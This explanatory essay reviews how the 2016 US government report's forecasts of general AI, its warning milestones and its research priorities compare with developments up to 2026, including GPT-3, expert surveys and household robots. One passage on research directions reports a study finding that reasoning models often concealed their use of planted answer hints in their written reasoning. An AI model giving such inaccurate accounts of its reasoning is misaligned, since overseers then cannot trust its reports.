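Grace and colleagues also asked a smaller group when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. This group's forecast reached a 50 percent chance only after 122 years, much later than the forecast for tasks, even though the two questions sound almost the same because occupations are made up of tasks. The form of the answer also mattered. Respondents who named the year by which the chance would reach a given level expected a wait about 29 percent shorter than those who gave the chance for a given year, according to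 a regression that controlled for region, gender, seniority and citations.

Forecasts differed most by where respondents had taken their first degree. Those who took it in Asia forecast even odds after 30 years, and those who took it in North America after 74. The table applies the same constant-rate calculation to each group.

| Respondents and question | Even odds by | Implied chance by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
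| Müller and Bostrom, all (most professions) | 2040 | 44% |
| Müller and Bostrom, most-cited authors | 2050 | 33% |
| Grace and colleagues, all (every task) | 2061 | 27% |
| Grace and colleagues, first degree in Asia | 2046 | 37% |
| Grace and colleagues, first degree in North America | 2090 | 17% |
| Grace and colleagues, all (every occupation) | 2138 | 11% |

"Very unlikely" fits the last two rows, and "unlikely" fits the other four. The researchers at the White House workshops were presumably mostly based in America, so Holdren and Smith may well have faithfully reported what they heard. But they heard from one part of a field that disagreed a great deal. Forecasts differed more by geography than by expertise, and neither citations nor seniority predicted the dates a researcher gave.

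The council's claim of a consensus among the "private-sector expert community" is hard to check, because only about a fifth of Grace and colleagues' respondents worked in industry and neither survey gave separate results for industry respondents.

### Later surveys

Researchers' long-range forecasts hardly changed for six years. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a late-2019 survey in which researchers gave even odds that machines would match people at almost every task by 2060. Researchers new to the survey held much the same views as those surveyed in 2016, although they expected several nearer milestones sooner. A government that consulted the experts again when revising its strategy in 2019 would have found no reason to change its long-range forecast.

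*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the later rounds of the 2016 survey. The 2022 round gave a 50% chance that AI could do every task by 2060, only one year earlier than the 2016 forecast, even though GPT-3 had appeared in between. The next round, in autumn 2023, surveyed 2,778 researchers after ChatGPT's release and moved the date to 2047, 13 years earlier than the forecast made the year before. The wording of the question still mattered as much as ever, since respondents who named years gave a wait of 17 years and those who gave probabilities gave 34. The 2023 round put a 50% chance of AI being able to do every occupation much later, at 2116.

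The most recent broad panel survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), asked panellists in April and May 2026 when most of them would agree that general AI exists. The institute's definition requires a commercial system that beats the top tenth of professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance of this before 2100 and, if it happened, a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 50 percent chance by 2050. Multiplying the two answers gives, roughly, a 20 percent chance by 2039 and even odds only in the late 2050s. The panel's odds for 2036 could therefore still be described as "very unlikely", the phrase used in the October 2016 report.

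That counts only weakly in the council's favour, because the same panel underestimated how fast AI was improving. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80 percent success by the end of 2026. The median expert forecast was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had already reached 3.1 hours, with more than seven months left in the year.

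By the autumn, other forecasters had very different expectations. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed development. They mean a system so good that a company would rather dismiss its human researchers than give up its automated ones. Lifland and colleagues have long predicted earlier dates than most, but by November, according to Croxton (2026) in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, other experts thought superintelligent AI might come as soon as the following year.

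### How the near-term forecasts turned out

We can't yet check a forecast for 2061, but in 2016 Grace and colleagues also asked about 32 specific tasks, and the forecast dates for many of them have passed. The middle column gives the year by which respondents thought there was a 50% chance that AI could do the task.

| Task | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | The program Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019 |
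| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2022 | No robot could do it by then |
| Write Python code for simple algorithms | 2024 | OpenAI's Codex did so in 2021 |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns high grades | 2026 | Chatbots could do so by about 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for students | 2050 | Reached by 2026 |
| Routinely prove theorems worthy of top journals | About 2060 | Largely reached in 2026 |

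Some of these verdicts are debatable. Pluribus won a series of hands against professionals, not a tournament. For research mathematics, the respondents had in mind a system that also comes up with the theorems, but people posed most of the famous problems AI has solved so far.

The researchers' forecasts for the poker, coding and essay tasks were right to within about three years. Their forecasts were decades too late for mathematics and too early for laundry. They seem to have ranked tasks by how hard people find them, but folding a shirt, which almost anyone can do, turned out to be harder for machines than winning the Putnam mathematics competition.

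Survey respondents continued to overestimate how long AI would take to solve major mathematical problems. In 2023 they thought AI would need 27 years to solve a long-standing open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that each carry a million-dollar award, according to Grace and colleagues. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the next round, in December 2024, had more than 1,000 respondents and a median date of about 2054. Todd dates the first such solution to September 2026, less than two years after that round.

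The council is hard to defend by pointing to expert opinion. The experts predicted the next few years reasonably well, but they did poorly on anything they considered far off, and they considered general AI the farthest off.

### Critics and supporters at the time

*Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, written by a 17-member panel for Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, was the other major assessment of 2016. It appeared a month before the October report, and the council cited it for the history of the field. The panel described how specialised AI might change a typical North American city, including its transport, health and schooling, and thought it unlikely that machines with long-term aims of their own would appear in the near future. This agrees with the council's view but adds little to it, because the panel looked only 14 years ahead and could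 have expected nothing dramatic by 2030 while keeping an open mind about 2036 or 2040.

The council's sharpest critic was Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist whose 2002 book *Super-Intelligent Machines* had called for democratic control of AI. The council had written that many people compared the promise of AI with the effects of mobile computing. In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, Hibbard (2016) thought the right comparison was the first appearance of life on Earth and the evolution of the human brain. He suspected that officials knew this and chose a milder comparison to avoid alarming the public.

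Hibbard argued that close correlations between mental behaviour and brain function show that minds have a physical basis, so technology will sooner or later produce brains as good as ours, and then better ones. Human brains are all roughly alike in intelligence, but artificial ones would vary in size as buildings and ships do. Wealthy people would buy more intelligence and use it to become wealthier, until a few very capable minds made the important decisions in terms that ordinary people could not follow. Hibbard therefore concluded that the public should have a right to know the purpose and means of every advanced AI system. Criminals might use this information to build harmful AI, so Hibbard proposed that governments look for dangerous systems as they already look for nuclear and biological weapons.

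None of this contradicts the official forecast, because Hibbard argued that general AI was physically possible but did not say when it would arrive. The disagreement was about how much general AI would matter and what people should be told beforehand. Hibbard showed more foresight than most about the nearer future, predicting that people would adopt talking machines as constant, intimate companions and that those machines would be able to manipulate them.

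MIRI, which took the risk of superintelligence more seriously than almost anyone, called the council's recommendations on general AI "reasonable". Its director, Nate Soares, had advised the White House against broad regulation, arguing that experts were very uncertain about the future of AI and that AI research could save many lives. He wanted funding for technical safety work, and cooperation between countries and companies so that they would not race each other. Andrew Critch, also of MIRI, added that researchers should not approach the final development of superintelligent machines by building something and seeing what happens. He said they needed a theory first, so the work had to begin early, no matter when such machines might arrive.

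None of the excerpts in MIRI's selection of responses to the government contains an early date for general AI, even though MIRI picked responses about safety and long-term outcomes, where such dates should have been easiest to find. Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI described aligning AI with its users' values as a task for "the very long term". Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a think tank, thought general AI unlikely in the near term.

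A few submissions described ways progress might speed up. Manuel Beltran of Boeing argued that engineers could already model parts of the brain, so the path to imitating more of it was "pretty well set". Anthony Aguirre, for the Future of Life Institute, described a "virtuous cycle" in which research produces valuable systems whose profits pay for more research. Today's systems did not come from the route Beltran described. Aguirre's cycle describes the following decade well, but he used it to argue that the market would neglect work on safety and ethics, and he made no forecast of general AI.

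The researchers surveyed disagreed about dates, but most of them did not write to the White House. So the council did not dismiss a group of informed people who predicted early dates.

### Hindsight

The past decade's progress in AI was probably harder to foresee in 2016 than it now seems. Müller and Bostrom had asked experts to tick the approaches likely to contribute most to high-level machine intelligence. Cognitive science came first, with 48 percent, followed by neural networks with 40 percent, faster hardware with 37 and large-scale datasets with 36. Large language models combine the last three, but the answers did not single out that combination.

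People much closer to the events did little better. Todd expected faster progress than most but gave AI only a 7 percent chance of solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a similar underestimate in programming. The median expert expected the best model to score 14 percent on a set of hard problems in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent on one version of the test soon after the survey closed.

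Not every forecast underestimated AI progress. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that respondents to an earlier forecasting survey were about right on benchmark scores for 2025, though too low on revenue. Their median date for machines that beat humans at every cognitive task was 2030, so they were not a typical group. But if specialists could miss by years when forecasting only a year or two ahead, it is unreasonable to expect officials in 2016 to have foreseen the AI of 2026.

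The council's footnote that long-range forecasts rarely beat coin-flips counts against its own forecast. But its defenders can reply that the footnote applies equally to other people's forecasts, so the council had no duty to adopt the 44 percent implied by a small and lopsided survey. It could instead assume that a technology nobody knows how to build will probably not exist in 20 years, an ordinary rule that is right far more often than wrong.

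That defence covers "probably not", and would cover "unlikely", but it does not cover "very unlikely" or a consensus on "at least decades", because both express more confidence than anyone ought to have when forecasting is poor. The drafters could have seen this at the time, since their own report included the survey, the warning about coin-flips and a range of expert dates that began in 2030. They could have written that most researchers expected a wait of more than 20 years while a substantial minority did not. That wording would have given officials a reason to ask what the government would do if the minority were right, whereas an official who reads "very unlikely" can reasonably put the matter aside.

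## Separate systems for separate tasks, and the milestones that would signal a change

An official who took the early dates for general AI seriously would have needed to know which signs to watch for. The National Science and Technology Council asked researchers about these signs at its 2016 workshops and printed their answers in the October report. The reason AI systems of the time could each do only one job helps explain which signs the researchers chose.

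### Why a system of 2016 did one job

The council was right that it had been "infeasible" to generalise a single narrow solution, but engineers had a general method in machine learning, which the council itself described as "a more general approach to finding solutions for many different problems". They could use the same training procedure to produce a fraud detector or a cat recogniser, but could not reuse the resulting system for a different task.

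Most of these systems came from supervised learning, in which people supply the right answer for every training example. This tied a system to its task in several ways:

- The examples covered only that task. A million log-ins marked fraudulent or genuine contain nothing about tumours.
- Engineers chose an objective function, the formula that scores a model's answers during training, to suit the task.
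- The output had a fixed form. A network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories has 1,000 outputs, so nobody can ask it for a translation, or even for a 1,001st category.

Teaching a system a second skill required new labels, a new output and more training, which tended to overwrite the first skill. Programs that learned from play did not transfer to other tasks any better. AlphaGo only took in positions on a Go board and output moves, and it needed an enormous amount of practice to do this. NITRD noted that a master learns from a few thousand games, while a person would need hundreds of years to play as many as AlphaGo did.

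Researchers could already reuse some systems for related tasks. They often adapted a network trained on ImageNet photographs to other pictures, such as medical scans, with far fewer new labels, because the edges and textures it had learned to detect occur in almost any image. But nobody could adapt the same network to answer legal questions.

Officials tended to treat the abilities that separated general AI from narrow AI as a single set. Michael Garris, co-chair of the council's AI subcommittee, compared the two in a 2017 slide deck, *National Strategy on Artificial Intelligence*. Narrow AI, which he labelled "Today's AI", learned from thousands of labelled examples and could not transfer its knowledge to other tasks. General AI, which he labelled "Future AI?", would learn from a few examples or from unstructured data, transfer what it knew, and have the full range of human cognitive abilities.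 Nothing guaranteed that the abilities he listed for general AI would arrive together, and they came years apart.

### What researchers told the White House to watch for

The council wanted to know how a government could recognise progress, and especially how it could tell that general AI might be approaching. It recommended that officials monitor the milestones researchers gave, which were of three kinds:

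- **Broader, less structured tasks.** Narrow systems would gradually widen until a single one covered many loosely defined jobs. The example was a housecleaning robot as capable as a person at the full range of routine cleaning.
- **One method in place of several.** AI relied on separate methods for different applications, and general AI would come from merging them. A milestone would be a single method that handled a domain which had previously needed more than one.
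- **Specific technical challenges, above all transfer learning.** This means applying what a model has learned on one task to new ones. A model trained to translate English into Spanish might then learn Chinese-to-French translation, or how to write poetry in Russian, much more quickly.

The researchers disagreed about how general AI would be reached. Those who named transfer learning thought that solving a hard technical problem would make new approaches possible. They did not expect general AI to come from gradual broadening or from merging existing methods.

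Some milestones were much easier to test than others. Anyone could tell whether a robot cleaned a house as well as a person. The milestone about methods had no threshold, and deep learning had arguably met it by 2016, since it had already replaced older, separate techniques for images and speech. The milestone that used the phrase "much more quickly" gave no number either, though an official could have set one by counting the examples a system needed for a new task. None of the milestones had a date.

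### How a model learns from text alone

In May 2020 OpenAI presented a system that did away with task-specific labels, objectives and outputs all at once. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, described GPT-3, a network with 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier language model that used all its parameters at every step. They built it by pretraining, which went roughly as follows:

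1. They gathered text. About 45 terabytes of web pages from 2016 to 2019 shrank to 570 gigabytes after filtering, and they added books, Wikipedia and a selection of better pages. They sampled the better sources more often, so the model saw Wikipedia about 3.4 times and less than half of the filtered web pages.
2. Software cut the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A token averaged about 0.7 of a word.
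3. The network received a stretch of text and gave a probability to every token that might come next.
4. A formula compared this with the token that really came next. If the network had given that token probability p, the penalty was −log p. A probability of 0.5 costs 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6.
5. The training program nudged all the parameters in the direction that would have lowered the penalty, and moved on to more text, until the model had processed 300 billion tokens.

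For a text of N tokens, x<sub>1</sub> to x<sub>N</sub>, training therefore reduces the average penalty

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(x<sub>t</sub> | x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>t−1</sub>).

Nobody has to label the text, because the next token is the right answer. The formula is the same for a recipe, a court judgment and a page of sums, but a network can only get good at predicting all of them by picking up many separate skills. For example, some web pages give a French sentence followed by its English version, and a network that can translate will predict the English better than one that can't. These skills came from whatever the text contained, without OpenAI choosing them one by one.

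### How a prompt replaces training

After pretraining, the model's parameters stay fixed. The user describes a task in ordinary text, and the model continues the text. To get a translation, the user might write several English phrases, each followed by its French version, and then one more English phrase. The most likely continuation is the French for that phrase. The same model can also be given scrambled words to unscramble.

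Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 with only an instruction (zero-shot), with an instruction and one worked example (one-shot), and with as many examples as fitted in the input, usually 10 to 100 (few-shot). Since 2018, the usual practice had been to pretrain a model and then fine-tune it, which means training it further on thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples for each task. Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters, so each task ends up with its own version of the model.

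One of their tests, LAMBADA, illustrates the effect of examples. The model reads a passage and has to supply its last word. Nothing in the text indicates that the passage ends after one more word, so a language model may continue with a phrase. GPT-3 got 76.2 percent right with no examples. When Brown and colleagues recast the test as filling in a blank and gave several examples, it got 86.4 percent. With one example it got only 72.5 percent, perhaps because one was not enough to show the pattern.

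### What GPT-3 could and could not do

| Test | No examples | One | Several | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 | 68.0 |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 | 68.0 |
| French to English | 21.2 | 33.7 | 39.2 | 35.0 |
| Romanian to English | 19.9 | 38.6 | 39.5 | 39.9 |
| English to Romanian | 14.1 | 20.6 | 21.0 | 38.5 |
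| Secondary-school reading exams (RACE) | 45.5 | 45.9 | 46.8 | 90.0 |

The translation scores are in BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely the wording matches human translations. The others are percentages.

The trivia result is impressive because the best earlier system could look things up in a library of 21 million documents, while GPT-3 had only its parameters. The Romanian-to-English result is more impressive. GPT-3's prompt held only 64 sentence pairs, from which a translator trained from scratch would have learned almost nothing, yet GPT-3 came within half a point of a system trained on 608,000 labelled examples.

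GPT-3 was poor at translating out of English. English made up 93 percent of the words in its training text, and the software that split text into tokens had been designed for English, which may explain why its Romanian was so bad. Brown and colleagues also doubted that the earlier French-to-English score, which GPT-3 beat, represented the best systems available.

GPT-3 had odd weaknesses for a system that could do so much. It scored 49.4 percent when asked whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, about the same as guessing. It could not reverse the letters of a word. It got all the two-digit additions right, but only 80 percent of the three-digit ones and about a tenth of the five-digit ones. It also had trouble with questions about everyday physics, such as whether cheese will melt in the fridge.

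Brown and colleagues could not tell how far GPT-3 learned new tasks from the prompt and how far it recognised tasks it had met in training. They thought it must have learned to translate during pretraining, in which case the 64 pairs mainly showed it which task to do. A word puzzle of a kind seldom found on web pages gives better evidence of new learning. The model had to recover a word after a random symbol or space was inserted between its letters. It succeeded 8 percent of the time with no examples, 45 percent with one, and 67 percent with a hundred. In arithmetic, GPT-3 was not just remembering sums, since a search of the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit additions found only 17.

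The clearest change from 2016 was in the number of labelled examples a system needed. On SuperGLUE, a group of eight language tests, GPT-3 needed fewer than eight examples per task to beat the language model BERT-Large, which had been fine-tuned on 125,000 examples, about 2,000 times as many in total. GPT-3 still scored far below the best fine-tuned system, at 71.8 against 89.0. The reduction also applied only to labelled examples, since GPT-3 was trained on far more text than any person reads in a lifetime.

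### From GPT-3 to the models of 2026

The work that followed GPT-3 still built on text prediction. Brown and colleagues had expected pure text prediction to run into limits, and suggested adding goals learned from people, reinforcement learning (training by reward), and images. OpenAI later did all three. It trained ChatGPT on people's judgements of its answers, released a version of GPT-4 in 2023 that could take in images, and used reinforcement learning to make its 2024 reasoning models.

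Users had meanwhile found that they could get better results from a pretrained model by changing the prompt. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook that its authors have kept updating, describes chain-of-thought prompting, in which the examples in the prompt include the intermediate steps as well as the answer. Adding "Let's think step by step" before the answer also helped. A model trained only to predict text could thus do some multi-step reasoning.

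Later chatbots could translate Chinese into French and write Russian verse on request, the tasks in the council's example. The models of 2026 write long programs and prove theorems, and they no longer have GPT-3's trouble with five-digit sums.

### Household robots in 2026

In July 2026 a start-up called Tau Robotics began sending humanoid robots to clean selected homes in San Francisco for $30 an hour, according to ABC News' *San Francisco company offers cleaning service using humanoid robots* (2026). Its chief executive, Alex Koch, said that current AI could not fully control a humanoid, so a person operates each one from a central location with help from AI. Koch said vacuuming was "working pretty well already" and that wiping a kitchen counter was "pretty doable". Even if the robots did both tasks without help, they would be doing only a small part of routine cleaning.

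Ken Goldberg, an engineering professor at Berkeley with 40 years in the field, told ABC News it would be very surprising if the robots could do "anything close to a useful job". Goldberg said that robots still found it hard to pick things up off the floor, and that wiping underneath things was very difficult. A company that sells cleaning has reasons to be optimistic, so Koch's admission that the robots need a human operator is stronger evidence than the praise of their vacuuming. Maxam (2026) reported in *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning* that the arrangement had not changed by December. The operator decides when the robot can do a task alone and when to take over.

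Tau's robots are not unusual in this. 1X sells a household humanoid called NEO for $20,000, but an operator in a virtual-reality headset controls it, according to *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) in the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра. In China, a firm in Wuhan announced free trials of 100 humanoids in ordinary homes from the third quarter of 2026. China Daily's *Robot housekeepers set to enter homes in trial* (2026) described this as a milestone for large-scale use, although a free trial of 100 machines is still an experiment.

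The obstacle seems to be control more than hardware. NEO's hands can sense touch and regulate their grip, but Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, judged that the robot still needed reliable autonomy before it could handle everyday chores. In 2016 NITRD listed abilities that robots lacked, including generalising their skills and handling a variety of objects dexterously, and most of that list still applied ten years later.

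Part of the reason is probably a lack of data. GPT-3 could be trained on hundreds of billions of words that people had already written, but there is no comparable record of the forces and finger movements involved in clearing a table. Mistakes in a kitchen are also harder to recover from than a chatbot's bad sentence, because a robot that drops a glass has to deal with the pieces before it can try again.

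### Scoring the milestones

The council's first milestone needs two rows, because events separated the general idea from the example.

| Milestone | Met? | Evidence | What people can dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| One system for broader, less structured tasks | Yes, for work on a computer, between 2022 and 2026 | ChatGPT handled requests of almost any kind; agents now do software jobs that take a skilled person a day or more | The tasks are nearly all digital, and agents still fail often on the longest ones |
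| A robot that cleans as well as a person | No | Tau's robots and NEO depend on human operators | Companies and academics disagree about how close it is |
| One method in place of several | Yes, between 2020 and 2023 | GPT-3 did translation, trivia and arithmetic with one objective; GPT-4 added images | Deep learning may have met it before 2016; many systems still combine several methods |
| Transfer learning | Yes, in May 2020 | GPT-3 did new tasks from a handful of examples | It may have recognised some tasks from training instead of learning them |

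In May 2022 DeepMind gave another example of one method replacing several. Its system Gato used a single network, with the same parameters for every task, to play Atari games, describe pictures, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm. Gato was mediocre at some of these tasks, but the milestone did not require high performance.

GPT-3 is a better candidate for the transfer learning milestone than an earlier Google translation system, because GPT-3's new tasks included unrelated ones. In November 2016, a month after the October report, Google researchers described a system that had been trained to translate between Japanese and English and between Korean and English, and could then translate directly between Japanese and Korean. This is close to the council's example, but the system had already been trained on all three languages and could only translate.

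GPT-3 also reversed the order that the council had imagined. In the council's example, a model masters one narrow task and carries its knowledge over to the next. GPT-3 acquired a broad mixture of skills from its training text before anyone had specified a task, and users then picked the skill they wanted. On a strict reading, the milestone as described has never been the main route to broad capability, though the difference probably wouldn't have mattered to an official.

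### Whether they gave useful warning

Transfer learning was the best of the warning signs. GPT-3 demonstrated it three years and seven months after the October report, two and a half years before ChatGPT and six years before AI began to settle famous problems in mathematics. Those later systems also grew out of the same technique. Once one network could learn many tasks from text, one method replaced several almost automatically, and soon afterwards a single system could do a wide range of loosely defined work. These milestones turned out to be stages of one route to general AI, though the researchers of 2016 had offered them as rival routes.

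Still, an official could easily have missed the signal. GPT-3 scored below specialised systems on most reading tests and no better than chance on some comparison tasks, so its scores suggested a versatile but second-rate tool. The trend across model sizes was more informative. Brown and colleagues had trained models of eight sizes, from 125 million parameters upwards, and *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) reproduced their average accuracy over 42 tests. Accuracy rose with size, and it rose faster when the models were given examples. GPT-2, less than a hundredth the size of GPT-3, had mostly lacked the ability to do a new task from a few examples.

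*Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that participants in a workshop on GPT-3 found it remarkable that its abilities came merely from enlarging the model and its training data. Several correctly expected larger models to keep improving. But in Grace and colleagues' 2022 survey, researchers' forecast date for human-level AI had moved by only one year since 2016. Since specialists hardly changed their forecasts after a milestone passed, a government office with a checklist of milestones probably wouldn't have either.

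The milestone about a single method would have been of little use to that office. It had no threshold, so someone could have declared it met in 2016, 2020 or 2023, and the office would have had no reason to act in one of those years rather than another.

The cleaning robot failed in the opposite way. It was the most concrete milestone and the easiest to check, so it would have appealed to anyone who wanted a clear test. But a government that waited for it would still have been waiting in December 2026, when AI agents were already doing software jobs that take a skilled person a day or more. It was a poor guide because it required a machine to handle physical objects, while the council had defined general AI by cognitive tasks, all of which a machine could in principle do without that ability.

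That defence of the AI is only partly convincing. A person in a headset can steer a robot through chores that its own software can't manage, so the missing part is mostly perception, planning and judgement about physical objects, which are cognitive abilities by any ordinary definition. Officials could not have used the cleaning robot to predict when powerful AI would arrive, but its absence is one of the better reasons to doubt that the AI of 2026 covers "the full range".

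## Research directions expected to produce the next advances

The researchers at the White House workshops described what progress would look like, but governments also had to decide which research would produce it. Their lists of research priorities are the most detailed record of how officials expected AI to advance. Each item was a bet on a line of research, and some bets were much larger than others. Some items were probably listed because an agency or ministry wanted them there.

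### Three waves of AI

In the US research plan, the National Science and Technology Council divided AI research into three waves:

- **Handcrafted knowledge**, at its height in the 1980s. Engineers collected what a human expert knew and wrote it down as "if-then" rules. The resulting systems could reason about a narrow problem but could not learn or cope with uncertainty.
- **Machine learning**, from the 2000s onwards. Engineers used statistical methods to find patterns in large amounts of data, which gave people spam filters, speech recognition and free online translation.
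- **Explanatory and general AI**, a "possible" wave that the council thought was just beginning in 2016. These systems would explain their outputs, accept corrections, talk naturally with people and handle new tasks by generalising from past experience.

John Launchbury of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, sat on the task force that drafted the plan, and presented much the same scheme in a public talk in 2017.

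The council saw explanation as a goal, and also suggested that it might help make the new systems general. The systems would build explanatory models of whole classes of things in the world. These models might give them "meaning" or "understanding", which could in turn widen what they were able to do. For example, a program that has only found patterns in the records of collapsed bridges can't help an engineer much with a new design, but one with a model of why bridges collapse might.

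The slide deck *Frontier AI Progress and Talent Training in the Era of Large Models*, by Ji Rongrong (2026), a computer scientist at Xiamen University in China, gives the same history a different ending. It also starts with rules and moves on to machine learning, using the example of a small model trained on labelled translations, which can give the French for "computer" but cannot answer 1 + 2. The last stage is pretraining on unlabelled text, starting with GPT-3, and does not involve explanation.

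The council was right that AI systems would learn to talk with people and take on unfamiliar tasks, but these abilities did not come from making systems explainable. GPT-3 was as opaque as the networks of 2016. A network that predicts text so well has arguably formed some internal models of the world, and researchers who study the insides of networks have found partial evidence of this. But those models emerged from training rather than design, and nobody can inspect or correct them in the way the council had in mind.

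Reasoning models write out steps that look like an explanation. To test whether people can rely on those steps, Anthropic in 2025 slipped hints about the answers into its questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25 percent of the time, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 39 percent.

### The American research list

The council listed nine areas for long-term research. Some of its requests could appear in a research plan today, such as theoretical work on why machine learning performs so well in practice, and methods for learning from several types of data at once. Its treatment of small data, chips and "scalable" AI better shows how it expected AI to advance.

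The council saw a "significant gap" between how algorithms learned and how people do. Medical students, for instance, can learn a procedure by watching an experienced doctor. The council wanted foundational research on new approaches that would narrow the gap. GPT-3 met the practical need by eliminating most of the labelling, but it still needed far more text than a person does, so the scientific question of how to make machines learn more like people remained open.

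The council credited the revival of deep learning to graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. It expected chips designed for AI to do better still, and gave "neuromorphic" processors as an example. These loosely imitate the brain, often saving energy by letting each artificial neuron stay idle until a signal reaches it. The general expectation was sound. Google had announced its own neural-network chip in May 2016, and companies have trained the leading models on GPUs and specialised chips like Google's, not on neuromorphic processors.

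The council used "scalable AI" to mean groups of AI systems that cooperate on jobs too large for one of them, perhaps with people in the team or in charge of it. A group of drones searching a flooded town would be an example. The council was concerned with how such a team should plan. A team that takes orders from one central planner can fail entirely if the planner breaks down or loses contact. Sharing the planning among the members avoids this, but the algorithms are harder to design and often less efficient. "Scalable AI" now suggests bigger models trained on more data, but the council did not raise the possibility under this heading that one system might become more capable simply by growing.

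### The 2019 update

Officials had more evidence when they revised the plan in 2019. Google had released the language model BERT in autumn 2018, and OpenAI had announced GPT-2 in February 2019. Both companies had pretrained their models on large amounts of text.

The council's Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, which led the revision, kept the 2016 passages on teams of systems, learning from few examples and brain-like chips. The new introduction omits the three waves. The committee added calls for machine-learning systems that keep learning as they interact with the world, and for ways to fit learned models into "comprehensive reasoning architectures". It also listed eight research areas "beyond ML". The first was commonsense reasoning, which draws on everyday knowledge such as the fact that an upside-down cup won't hold tea. Knowledge representation was fourth and natural language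 processing sixth.

The committee thus treated language as a field outside machine learning, only a year before GPT-3. Its additions also favoured reasoning systems with a designed structure. The opposite view was available at the time in *The Bitter Lesson*, a March 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. He argued that general methods that use more computing power had repeatedly beaten methods that build in human knowledge. The committee did cite an OpenAI post on the growth of computing power in AI training, but only in a footnote to a sentence about data, hardware and security.

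This was understandable. GPT-2 wrote fluent paragraphs that often drifted into nonsense, and many researchers took this as proof that something like common sense was missing. They may have been right about that but wrong to think it required a separate component, since later models became much better at everyday reasoning without one.

### China's eight theories and eight technologies

China's State Council drew up a longer list of eight "basic theories" and eight "key general technologies", many of which overlap. The table uses DigiChina's translation, corrected in places from the Chinese text.

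| Direction | As a basic theory | As a key technology |
|---|---|---|
| Big data and knowledge | Getting from data to knowledge, and from knowledge to decisions | Knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between things, such as "Paris – capital of – France", for billions of things |
| Cross-media | Perceiving and learning from sight, sound and language | Describing, analysing and generating several media with one system |
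| Swarm | How large groups organise themselves and learn together | Collaboration over the internet among some ten million participants |
| Hybrid | Combining human and machine thinking, with a "human in the loop" | Shared control, as when a driver and a computer steer a car together |
| Autonomous | How unmanned machines coordinate and decide | Drones, self-driving vehicles and ships, and service robots |
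| High-level machine learning | Small samples, unlabelled data, learning by reward and other methods | – |
| Brain-inspired | Imitating how the brain encodes, remembers and learns | Neural-network processors and brain-like chips |
| Quantum | Using quantum computers to speed up machine learning | – |
| Virtual reality | – | Virtual characters and objects that behave in a lifelike way |
| Language | Part of big-data intelligence | Understanding and generating text in many languages and styles |

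China's AI plan listed so many research directions that at least one was almost bound to succeed. In *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), Rogier Creemers, one of the translators, compared the plan to a "Santa's list" and suspected that some passages were there to keep parts of the bureaucracy happy. It is therefore more useful to look at how the State Council ranked the directions.

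The Chinese State Council's 2017 New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan singled out high-level machine learning, brain-inspired computing and quantum computing as directions that might change the whole paradigm of AI. Only machine learning has done so. The State Council wanted machine-learning research to produce AI that was easy to interpret and good at generalising, the same qualities the Americans had hoped for in their "third wave" of AI. The systems that followed generalise well but are still hard to interpret.

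The State Council also planned a flagship research project. The Chinese text lists five theories and five technologies for it, covering the big-data, cross-media, swarm, hybrid and autonomous directions in the table. Neither language processing nor high-level machine learning is among them. The list ends with a word for "and so on", so officials could still have funded both, but evidently neither was among the first examples they thought of.

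The State Council's most ambitious research aim by far was to build hybrid-intelligence systems whose "learning and reflection approach or exceed human intelligence levels". It set no date for this, although it dated many of its other goals. The aim is hard to interpret because a hybrid system includes a person. If the person and machine could meet it together, a pathologist and an AI system had already done so for one task in 2016, when they made fewer errors together than either made alone. If the machine had to match human thinking by itself, the State Council was describing something close to general AI.

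### Where the successful directions went

The most valuable item on China's list was unsupervised learning, or learning from unlabelled data. The State Council called it a difficult problem that needed a breakthrough. In the same passage, it asked for data-driven "cognitive computing models" with language understanding at their core, a description that fits large language models well. The Chinese text also lists research on mathematical models of data-driven general AI, which DigiChina translated as "common AI data models". The Chinese term for "general AI" can mean either human-level AI or AI for general use, so it doesn't prove that officials meant human-level AI.

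For language, the State Council wanted breakthroughs in grammatical logic, the representation of concepts and "deep semantic analysis", which is roughly how a linguist would analyze a sentence. OpenAI built GPT-3 without giving it any rules of grammar. The State Council had the right goal and one of the right ingredients but did not connect them.

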